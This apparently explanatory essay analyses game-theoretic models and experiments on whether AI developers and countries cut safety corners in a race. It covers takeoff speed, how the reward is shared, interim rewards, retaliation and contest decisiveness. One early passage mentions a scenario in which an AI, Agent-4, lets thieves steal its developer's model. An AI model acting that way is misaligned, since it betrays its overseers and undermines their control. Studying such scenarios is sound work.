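The author expects a close race to shift computing power from safety to capability, and in the scenario OpenBrain devotes only 3 percent of its computing power to safety. But rivalry also pushes companies to release their models early, so the public sees the dangers sooner. NeuroMorph raises the share it devotes to safety from 4 to 9 percent after one of its models causes four deaths in hospitals. The combined American project later devotes 20 percent to safety.

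Developers could also stay level without threats, by sharing what they learn. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, however fast AI could improve. They would then have so little reason to hurry that takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18. The division of the reward can therefore determine the speed of takeoff, as well as the reverse. In practice, laboratories would publish some findings late and omit others, which would restore some of the incentive to race.

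### Four combinations of speed and reward

| Takeoff and reward | What could produce it | Incentive to cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one winner | AI improves itself before rivals can copy it or interfere | Strong, because a small delay can cost everything. A leader that is far ahead can afford caution, but a desperate rival may gamble |
| Fast, divided | Rivals steal the leading AI, share discoveries or force the leader to bargain | Depends on how much more the leader expects to get than the others |
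| Gradual, one winner | One competitor hoards discoveries or reinvests its profits until nobody can catch up | Strong early on, before the lead becomes permanent, and affects the rush to sell and build as well as research |
| Gradual, divided | Competitors copy one another, trade and win back customers | Depends on what a competitor loses by being behind for a while |

The two developers in the opening example show how much the division of the reward matters. With a prize of 100 for the winner, a developer that hurried alone had an 80 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 64, compared with 45 if both were careful. If the developers instead expect the leader to get 60 and the other to get 40, a developer that hurries alone is still 80 percent likely to lead, but its expected payoff falls to 44.8, just below the 45 from mutual caution. If its rival hurries, it can expect 35.2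 by being careful and 35 by hurrying too. Both developers therefore choose to be careful, regardless of how long the takeoff lasts.

A division reduces corner-cutting only if the competitors expect it beforehand. OpenBrain and its rivals hurry because each thinks that slowing down means losing, and none of them foresees the bargain. A fast takeoff that ends in a division could therefore involve as much corner-cutting as one with a single winner.

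In a gradual takeoff with one winner, competitors have more time to learn from accidents, but the decisive period may come early. The companion essay to RAND's report warns that a follower has only a narrow window to respond. The pressure to hurry could therefore peak while AI still seems fairly safe and regulators see little reason to act.

A gradual takeoff with divided rewards doesn't remove the pressure to race either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits whether they lead or follow, but they still race if the hazard is low enough.

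### What takeoff speed stands in for

A fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely partly because theft, negotiation and regulation take time. But the time they take can vary. Kokotajlo and Davidson debated this in the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that even a small country could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

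They disagreed mainly about imitation. Suppose engineers normally need a year to copy a rival's product, and the leader starts to make progress 100 times as fast. If copying still takes a year, the leader makes 100 years of progress, at the old pace, before the copy is finished. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, it takes less than four days, and the leader makes only one year of progress in that time, as before. A faster takeoff therefore helps the leader only to the extent that copying speeds up less than the leader's progress does.

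Kokotajlo expects followers that copy the leader to fall far behind, because they would have only human engineers or much weaker AI. Davidson replied that followers might be able to buy the leader's AI, especially if several American companies were competing to sell it. He also expects the rapid improvement in software to run out while countries are still building robots and factories, which could give followers years to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the two stages will overlap, and that the leader could control more than half of the useful economy by then.

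Kokotajlo also expects secrets to become easier to keep. Once AI does all the research, no employee will know enough to leak anything important, and human spies will have no research jobs to take. This assumes that the AI is loyal, but in the close-race scenario Agent-4 lets the thieves in.

A leader that can keep its secrets may still need other companies, which gives them bargaining power. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-place AI company. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire its suppliers, while Davidson thinks working around ASML would take many months. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest point was that the leader might sabotage its rivals for years, so ASML would have no other AI company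 to wait for.

Even a winning alliance would have to bargain over its gains. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold an alliance together. If the members must instead keep one another satisfied, they will probably divide the winnings.

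The remaining assumption is that the leading country could conquer others. In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons still protect both from American domination. Davidson replied, much as Aschenbrenner argues, that a country with a large enough lead could eventually prevent retaliation. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could make this possible. Few people are well placed to judge this because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, AI experts lack expertise in nuclear deterrence and nuclear experts don't necessarily follow the latest advances in AI.

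If nuclear deterrence survives, a country that loses even a very fast race can keep its independence, so its payoff is well above zero. If AI can defeat deterrence, a country that pulls ahead slowly could also end up with everything, as long as its rivals don't attack while they still can.

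## How large the final prize is compared with the rewards along the way

An AI company earns money from the models it sells now, and it may also expect a reward for being first to build something far more capable. People who expect a decisive prize think this second reward is much larger than the first, while people who see no finish line doubt that it exists. A model that includes both rewards can cover the cases between these two views. It can also vary the size of the prize separately from how far in the future it is, since a huge prize that is decades away may affect this year's decisions less than this year's sales do.

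### A race that pays in every round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers that includes both a final prize and rewards along the way. In each round the developers divide a market worth b. Whoever finishes first also receives the final prize, B, which they split if they finish together. A careful developer pays a safety cost, c, in every round and needs W rounds to finish. A developer that ignores safety saves this cost and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds and takes a larger share of the market until then. But it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. This risk grows with the share of rounds in which it ignores safety, up to a maximum of p.

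In the main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000. If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round of work, or 25 times the market reward. If W is 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the market reward is 400 times as large. The two are equal when W is 2,500.

The table gives a developer's average payoff per round, assuming that customers never find out who ignores safety.

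| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 51 | 1.0 |
| Ignores safety | Careful | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 2.4 × (1 − p) |
| Careful | Ignores safety | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ignores safety | Ignores safety | 77 × (1 − p) | 2.0 × (1 − p) |

Han and colleagues predict behavior by modeling 100 developers that compete in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies have earned more. Some developers are always careful, some never are, and others start out careful and then copy their rival's previous choice.

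### When the prize is close

In the 100-round race, market income is small enough to ignore, and two short calculations give the main results.

The first comparison is between two careful developers and two that ignore safety. Either pair splits the prize equally, but the pair that ignores safety finishes in two-thirds as many rounds, so its average payoff per round is 1.5 times as high. It keeps that payoff with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Both developers are better off being careful if 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33.

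In the second calculation, Han and colleagues predict which behavior spreads by comparing how each does on average against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. If half the prize is one unit, a careful developer gets one unit against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 1. A careless developer gets two units against a careful rival and one against another careless one. Those three units count as 4.5 because it finishes sooner, and it keeps them with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk. Careful behavior spreads only if 4.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/4.5, or 0.78.

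When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, but careless behavior spreads anyway. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two careful developers each average 51 a round. If one drops its precautions, its average rises to 61, but if both do, each averages 31.

In the upper part of this range, above a risk of about 0.67, a developer whose rival is careful does worse by dropping its precautions, so two careful developers have no reason to change. Careless behavior still spreads through a mixed population, because a careful developer that meets a careless one gets almost nothing. A reliable way to tell which rivals are careful would help more here than at a risk of 0.6, where a developer gains by dropping its precautions even if it trusts its rival to be careful.

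Once the prize is much larger than the market, neither threshold depends on B, because making the prize ten times larger multiplies both the gain from winning and the loss from a setback by ten. The number of developers does affect the upper threshold, which rises to 0.94 with five developers instead of two because it becomes more likely that at least one will ignore safety and take the whole prize. The lower threshold stays at 0.33.

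Han and colleagues also conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk is below 0.33, because ignoring safety then gives developers a higher average payoff. That conclusion depends on how developers value time. Two careless developers divide the same 10,000 as two careful ones, and are better off only because they finish in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much per round. If developers cared only about the total, and finishing early did not let them start earning from something else, ignoring safety together would win them no more of the prize and would add a risk of losing it.

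### When the prize is far away

In the million-round race, nearly all income comes from the market. Two developers that ignore safety each earn 2 units a round, while two careful developers each earn 1 after paying for precautions. The developers that ignore safety therefore earn more on average as long as the setback risk is below 0.5.

Developers in this race often become careful anyway, because they can retaliate effectively by copying a rival's previous choice. A developer that does this loses a little to a careless rival in the first round and then matches it for the rest of the race. In the 100-round race, retaliation comes too late, because a rival that ignored safety in the first round is already ahead and will take the whole prize. With a distant prize, careful behavior spreads once the risk exceeds 0.25. At risks between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are careful even though they would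 earn more if they were all careless. At a risk of 0.4, for example, two careless developers earn an average of 1.2 each, compared with 1 each for two careful ones. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

That advice rests on several assumptions, including one about which developers can suffer a setback. In the payoff formulas, a developer that ignores safety only in retaliation finishes second and bears no setback risk, even though it ignores safety in almost every round. If it bore the same risk as its rival, careful behavior would spread only at risks above 0.5, where it is also better for both developers, so there would be no excess caution to correct. The conclusion still holds if customers are likely to notice carelessness. If they have a 50 percent chance in each round of discovering an unsafe product and refusing to buy it, developers become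 careful at any level of risk, although carelessness would still give them a higher average payoff at risks below 0.33.

With no chance of discovery, the break-even risk equals the share of a developer's income that precautions consume. That share is one-half in the example. If it were a tenth, developers would gain from being careless together only when the risk was below 10 percent.

The most important assumption Han and colleagues make is that social welfare is the average payoff of the developers. They also study a version in which a setback hurts a careful rival, but no one outside the race loses anything. At a risk of 0.2, two careless developers earn 3.2 a round between them, compared with 2 for two careful ones. A 20 percent chance of an accident that caused a loss to outsiders equivalent to 6 a round, or one and a half times the value of the market, would cancel this gain. The advice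 may be reasonable for a product that could fail and bankrupt its maker, but it does not apply to a catastrophe that harms everyone.

Discovery also matters less to a developer in the 100-round race than when the prize is distant. If customers reject its product, the developer loses that round's income. When the prize is distant, that income is nearly all it has at stake. In the 100-round race, the loss is at most a few units, while the prize is worth at least 100 a round. A penalty that takes away current sales may therefore do little to restrain a company that expects to win something much larger soon.

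In these calculations, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers in networks instead. Little changed when each developer had the same number of rivals, but careless behavior became much rarer, in both short and long races, when a few had very many rivals and most had few. A race between a few widely connected companies and many smaller ones might therefore be safer than the basic model predicts, although Han and colleagues would count the extra caution as a loss in a long race with low risk.

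Nobody knows W for AI, so developers have to act on a guess. The journal version of the paper, *To Regulate or Not*, points out that believing in a race can make it real through its consequences. A company that thinks the prize is 100 rounds away has reason to act as if it were, even if it is actually a million rounds away.

### What second place is worth

The runner-up gets none of the final prize in Han and colleagues' model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and receives the larger reward, but the other also gains by adopting the technology. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by a fixed amount to reflect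 the added danger, whoever wins.

Suppose first place is worth 10 and the loss from danger is 1. If the countries choose the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to 0.3.

| A country's choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff if second place is worth 2 | Expected payoff if second place is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6.0 | 8.0 |
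| Accelerate | Careful | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Careful | Accelerate | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5.0 | 7.0 |

When second place is worth 2, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6 by both being careful. When second place is worth 6, they face a coordination game. A country that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too, and mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

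In general, a country benefits from accelerating alone if the gain exceeds the loss from danger. The gain is the increase in its chance of being first, here 0.2, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If that difference is 8, the gain is 1.6, which exceeds the loss of 1. If it is 4, the gain is only 0.8. The game changes when second place is worth 5, half as much as first, because the gain then equals the loss.

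Raising the value of second place from 2 to 6 also raises the total value of AGI, but the game can change without that increase. If first place were worth 8 and second place 4, the countries would still share 12, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual caution would become an equilibrium.

Even then, each country accelerates if it expects the other to. One reason is that the model subtracts the same amount for danger whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by accelerating when its rival already is. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. With second place worth 6, if a second accelerating country raised the amount subtracted by more than 0.8, each country would prefer to be careful whatever its rival did.

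In Han and colleagues' short race, making the prize larger had no effect, because a setback destroyed the prize along with everything else. Here the danger causes a fixed loss. If first and second place were worth 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 0.8 to 8 while the loss stayed at 1, and the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Whether a larger prize encourages recklessness depends partly on whether a catastrophe would destroy the prize or only reduce its value.

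### Adding income before the prize

Abraham and colleagues then add interim rewards to the model. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability. If it does not arrive, both countries collect an interim reward and continue to the next round. They collect an average of one such reward before AGI arrives if the chance that it does not arrive in a given round is 0.5, and an average of nine if that chance is 0.9.

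In the prisoner's dilemma, accelerating alone raises a country's final payoff by 0.6. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution is an equilibrium when careful development earns enough extra along the way to make up for that 0.6. This requires more than 0.6 extra per round if there is one interim reward, but only about 0.07 if there are nine, because the small advantages add up. Careful development might earn more if, for example, customers preferred reliable products or governments gave contracts to companies with good safety records.

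Rewards along the way can also favor haste. Companies that release new models sooner may earn more from them, and if so, each additional round of waiting for the final prize adds to the reward for haste. The table shows how much a country gains over the whole race if it alone accelerates. In the third column, second place is worth 2 and the reward per round is 0.1 higher for careful development. In the last column, second place is worth 6 and the reward per round is 0.1 higher for acceleration.

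| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Average number of interim rewards | Gain from accelerating when caution pays more per round | Gain from accelerating when haste pays more per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −9.3 | 9.7 |

Moving AGI further away makes caution worthwhile in the third column, where the countries begin in a prisoner's dilemma, but unprofitable in the last column, where they begin in a coordination game. The effect differs because a more distant prize makes the interim rewards more important, and those may favor caution or discourage it.

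This seems to contradict Han and colleagues' model, in which careless development always earns more per round, yet developers in a long race often become careful. The results differ because a setback in Han and colleagues' race destroys the income from every round, so the potential loss grows as the race gets longer. Abraham and colleagues' countries suffer the harm only once, when AGI arrives, and keep everything they earned before. After 99 interim rewards, a final loss of 1 hardly matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's endless game, by contrast, firms always have future profits to lose.

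The right description depends on the kind of accident. A company might lose its market because of a faulty product, as in Han and colleagues' model. Harm that appears only after AGI exists would not cancel the profits companies had already collected, although survivors might be unable to use them.

Laboratories would still have reasons to hurry if the prize were smaller. Besides the contest itself, Gan's condition for racing includes how much they discount the future and how much of the danger falls on others.

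Abraham and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions about timing. The first is that accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but does not make AGI arrive any sooner, so countries never give up future interim rewards by rushing. The second is that the chance of arrival is the same in every round, though in practice it might rise as research accumulates. If the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the extra reward needed to keep countries careful would increase about ninefold. An agreement that worked while AGI seemed distant could then fail as AGI came closer, even if nobody's view of the danger had changed.

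### What retaliation changes

The calculations so far assume that a careful country stays careful even when its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues also consider the kind of threat that Fudenberg and Koh study, in which both sides stay careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

In the prisoner's dilemma with equal interim rewards, the threat of retaliation deters a country from breaking away. A country that breaks away has an advantage for only one round, because its rival then matches its pace and both face the danger. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, breaking away is worth 5.8, compared with 6 for continued caution. Without retaliation, breaking away would be worth 6.6.

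The threat can also outweigh a temptation present in every round. Suppose second place is worth 2, careful countries earn 1 each per round, and a country accelerating alone earns 1.2. The result depends on what the countries would earn per round if both accelerated.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Value of continued caution | Value of breaking away if joint acceleration pays 0.9 | Value of breaking away if joint acceleration pays 1.1 |
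|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.95 |
| 0.9 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |

If joint acceleration has a lower payoff than joint caution, a more distant AGI strengthens the threat because the punishment lasts longer. Abraham and colleagues prove that when AGI is distant enough, this difference in payoffs alone determines whether the threat works. If joint acceleration has the higher payoff, both countries eventually want the "punishment". In the last column, the threat barely works when AGI is likely to come soon and fails when it is likely to take longer.

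Joint acceleration might be less profitable if the countries were mainly taking customers from each other, since both would spend more to divide the same market. It would be more profitable if faster progress created new kinds of products. AI has created many such products, so companies might not see an industry-wide speed-up as much of a punishment.

Retaliation also depends on detecting the violation, and countries have less time to do that when AGI is close. If interim rewards are equal and AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, the threat of retaliation deters violations when the rival responds after one round, but not when the rival takes two. If the chance is 10 percent, the threat still works when the rival takes nine rounds to respond.

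These figures are optimistic because leads do not accumulate in the model. Once the rival speeds up too, each country again has an even chance of being first, regardless of the earlier acceleration. In Han and colleagues' 100-round race, one careless round gives a developer a lead that its rival can never close. If real AI leads persist, a country would need to detect violations much sooner or punish them in some way other than speeding up.

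### Two experiments with an idealized AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race based on Han and colleagues' model. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

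The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each. Payments in each round ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 units, so the prize was far larger than the total a player could earn along the way in a race of typical length. A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing all the money from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, and only this maximum differed between groups. Players who finished behind kept their round payments and faced no risk.

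The table shows the average earnings of players who made the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

If players had to commit to one choice, unsafe development would be best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, whatever the rival did. At 60 and 90 percent, each player would do best by matching the rival's choice, and both would earn much more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

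Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that people would act more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but from the second round onward, participants in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 percent of the time, a small but statistically significant difference from the other two groups. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behavior in the race either.

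In the clearest pattern, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This resembles the retaliation in the models, but Fernández Domingos and Han found it in an exploratory analysis and caution that it may not be causal.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind encourages risk-taking, is weaker. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just chosen safe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In a simpler version that did not separate players by their previous choices, participants who were behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe development. The claim may still be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

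Some unsafe development made sense even in the most dangerous version, where the maximum risk was 90 percent, because players could mix safe and unsafe choices. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice carries a risk of only 10 percent. It puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, and raises average earnings from 59 to about 99. The table makes high rates of unsafe development look irrational at this maximum risk, and the benefit of a single unsafe choice cannot explain why people chose unsafe development in more than half of their decisions.

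In the second experiment, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*) collected 420 records of the same game from seven language models, 60 from each, and compared them with the 340 human records. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

They also responded differently to danger. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano made mostly safe choices at every risk level. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54 percent, was nearly the same as people's. But people responded mainly to their rival's last move, while no single feature of the race predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. People varied much more from one another than each model did from one race to the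 next.

Pham and colleagues warn against reading these choices as evidence that a model understands the race. Another model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the game only 22 percent of the time. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking also raised unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts than of how AI systems would behave if companies let them make development decisions.

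Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe development. GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83 and 87 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that more competitors lead to more haste, because the payments in each round also changed with the number of players.

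Neither experiment varied how the prize was divided. The leader took all of it unless players tied, in which case they shared it. The researchers kept the prize at 100 and never changed how long the race was likely to last, so their results cannot show whether people become more careful when the prize is smaller or further away. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people took more risks when the rewards were closer to winner-take-all, but those experiments did not include a race in which players chose between speed and safety.

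Changing the game so that the leader receives 60 units and the other player 40 would test how much the size of the reward for being ahead affects people's choices. A single unsafe choice in a nine-round race against a safe rival would then raise average earnings by about 4 units instead of 40, while the maximum risk would still be 90 percent. If people chose unsafe development as often as in the original game, the size of the reward would matter less to them than these models assume.

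## How much a small lead changes the outcome

A competitor's gain from hurrying depends on how much better first place is than second, and on how much a small lead improves the competitor's chance of coming first. The second factor is the contest's decisiveness. In the opening example, the winner took the whole reward in both versions, but the developers hurried only in the more decisive one. Some of the corner-cutting that writers blame on winner-take-all prizes may come from decisiveness instead. Contest models can vary the prize and the decisiveness separately.

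### What two players spend on a prize

In Tullock's lobbying contest, two players spend x and y to win a favor worth Q. The first player wins with probability x^R/(x^R + y^R), so a larger exponent R makes the bigger spender more likely to win. The first player's expected payoff is that probability times Q, minus x.

Suppose two players are spending equal amounts on a prize of 100, and one considers spending 1 percent more. Its odds of winning (its chance divided by its rival's) would rise by R percent. Starting from even odds, that adds R/4 of a percentage point to its chance, which is worth R/4. If R is 1, the gain is 0.25. A player spending 10 would pay only 0.10 for this gain, so it spends more, while a player spending 40 would pay 0.40, so it cuts back. Both stop at 25, where the cost equals the gain. Baye and colleagues use calculus to derive the general result that each player spends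 QR/4, where Q is the prize.

| Exponent R | Chance of winning for a player who spends twice as much as its rival | Each player's spending on a prize of 100 | Each player's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 0 |

One player takes the whole prize in every row, yet spending is four times as high in the last row as in the first. Doubling the exponent raises spending as much as doubling the prize, because spending depends on their product. If the loser also gets something, Q is the difference between the winner's and the loser's payoffs. With 60 for the winner and 40 for the loser, each player spends only 5 when R is 1 and 10 when R is 2.

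The formula stops working when the exponent R is greater than 2. At R = 3, each player would spend 75 and expect to lose 25, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if one player spends nothing, the other needs only a tiny bid to win, which makes it worthwhile for the first to bid again. Baye and colleagues prove that the players instead choose their bids at random, and that their combined spending never exceeds the prize on average. If they can bid any amount, their combined spending equals the prize on average at every R above 2, so making the contest more decisive no longer raises average spending.

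This correction explains a puzzling result from an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people bid for $8. When the exponent was 1, they spent an average of $2.24 each, close to the predicted $2. When it was 3, they spent an average of $3.34, about 50% more. That is far less than the $6 that the faulty formula predicts, but within the correct limit of $4.

### A chance of the prize or a share of it

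Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the same formula can describe shares of a prize or chances of winning it. Two companies that divide a market worth 100 in proportion to their spending have the same expected payoffs as two that compete for one contract worth 100 with an exponent of 1. If they care only about average profit, they spend 25 each either way, so dividing the prize like this doesn't reduce the pressure to compete.

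Hirshleifer also proposes a contest formula based on the difference between the players' efforts instead of the ratio. If they make efforts C₁ and C₂, the first player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))), where k measures decisiveness. Under Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1, a player who leads by 10 units of effort has a 67 percent chance of winning against a rival who has made 10 units, but only 52 percent against one who has made 100. Under the difference formula with k at 0.04, the chance is 60 percent in both cases.

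The choice of formula affects whether both players might make no effort. Under Tullock's formula, a player whose rival makes no effort is certain to win with even the smallest effort, whereas under Hirshleifer's a tiny lead makes the odds only slightly better than even. If k is 0.04 and the prize is 100, the first unit of effort adds just under one percentage point to a player's chance of winning, which is worth slightly less than its cost of 1. Neither player then makes any effort, even though one of them will win the whole prize.

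Decisiveness also matters in an endless race. In the main example of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms continuously divide a prize according to a contest success function. If two level firms divide a fixed annual profit by Hirshleifer's formula, with decisiveness k set at 0.4 per year of progress, a firm that moves slightly ahead raises its profit at a rate of 20 percent for each year of lead. If it trusts its rival to stop when it does, it stops when the hazard reaches 0.2 a year, or 0.1 if k is 0.2.

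Winner-take-all and shared-prize contests can have different outcomes when competitors dislike risk. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, find that risk aversion makes no difference when players share the prize according to effort, but can change the outcome when one player takes it all. Players spend effort whether or not they win, which discourages a cautious player, but effort also makes losing less likely. The more cautious player always has the better chance of winning if there is a limit on how much the players can lose, but either player could have the better chance if there is no limit.

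The two kinds of payoff differ more when losing means ruin. Suppose the company that loses a contract also goes bankrupt, which costs it another 100, whereas a company with a modest share of a market survives. Winning the contract is then worth 200 more than losing it, so each company spends 50 on it, but would still spend only 25 on shares of the market. A government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second is in the same position as a company competing for the contract.

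The danger may also depend on how many competitors end up using the technology. If one developer takes the whole market, only one AI system may pose a risk of catastrophe. If two developers share the market, and each one's system has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk rises from 10 to 19 percent. Sharing the market could therefore be more dangerous even if it did not make anyone hurry.

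### An experiment on sharing and decisiveness

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared three ways of awarding the same prize. In new random pairs each round, 144 Purdue University students played 20 rounds of each contest for a prize of 100 tokens. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, which cost the square of the effort divided by 100, so an effort of 50 cost 25 tokens.

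A computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to get their performance. In half of the sessions, the number was between 0.5 and 1.5. In the other half, it was between 0 and 2, which gave luck a larger role. In one contest, the best performer took the whole prize. In another, the students entered a lottery for the prize, with chances proportional to performance. In the third, they shared the prize in proportion to performance.

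| Contest | Predicted effort, less luck | Average effort, less luck | Predicted effort, more luck | Average effort, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer takes all | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Lottery | 34.6 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Shared prize | 34.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

The lottery and the contest for the best performance both have one winner, but the lottery is less decisive. In the sessions with less luck, students made 11 units more effort when the best performer was certain to win than in the lottery, and 6 units more in the lottery than when they shared the prize. With more luck, the differences were 5 and 4 units. Decisiveness therefore accounted for roughly 60 percent of the gap in effort between the best-performance contest and the shared prize, although in theory it should have accounted for all of it. The lack of sharing accounted for the rest.

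Some students seem to have valued winning for its own sake. When Cason and colleagues offered them a contest with a prize of zero, nearly 60 percent still made a costly effort. Students who made more effort in that contest also tended to make more effort when there was money to win, especially in the lottery. Risk-averse students made less effort in all three contests, by about 3 to 6 units. The effect was smallest when the prize was shared, which is close to Skaperdas and Gan's prediction of no effect. Their prediction does not allow for luck, which made even the shares uncertain in this experiment.

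Students who put in extra effort in this experiment wasted only their own tokens, so the results are evidence about competitiveness rather than corner-cutting. Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race game included unsafe choices, but the player who was ahead always won, so it did not test the effect of how decisive a lead is.

### Decisiveness when a disaster is possible

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a decisiveness parameter, m, to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Two states compete, and each state's chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference formula, with scores (capability minus safety) in place of effort. If m is zero, the winner is random. As m approaches infinity, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the original model.

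The calculation is shortest when the states know they are equally capable. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is better than losing by s × e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity, so the state gains mεse/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its technology is now more likely to fail, so it loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me). Safety again depends on decisiveness, m, multiplied by enmity, which sets the difference between winning and losing. Halving either m or e therefore doubles safety, up to the maximum of 1.

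When enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and the states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for safety reduces to m/[4 ln cosh(m/2)], where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Safety again cannot exceed 1. The loser gets nothing in every row of the table.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk of disaster if the states know they are level | Risk if they know no capabilities |
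|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 33% | 12% |
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 31% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 42% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 46% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A prize that leaves the loser with nothing can produce complete safety or certain disaster, depending on decisiveness (m). Most of the increase in risk comes at fairly low values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know each other's capabilities, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, risk in their simulations rises steeply and then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

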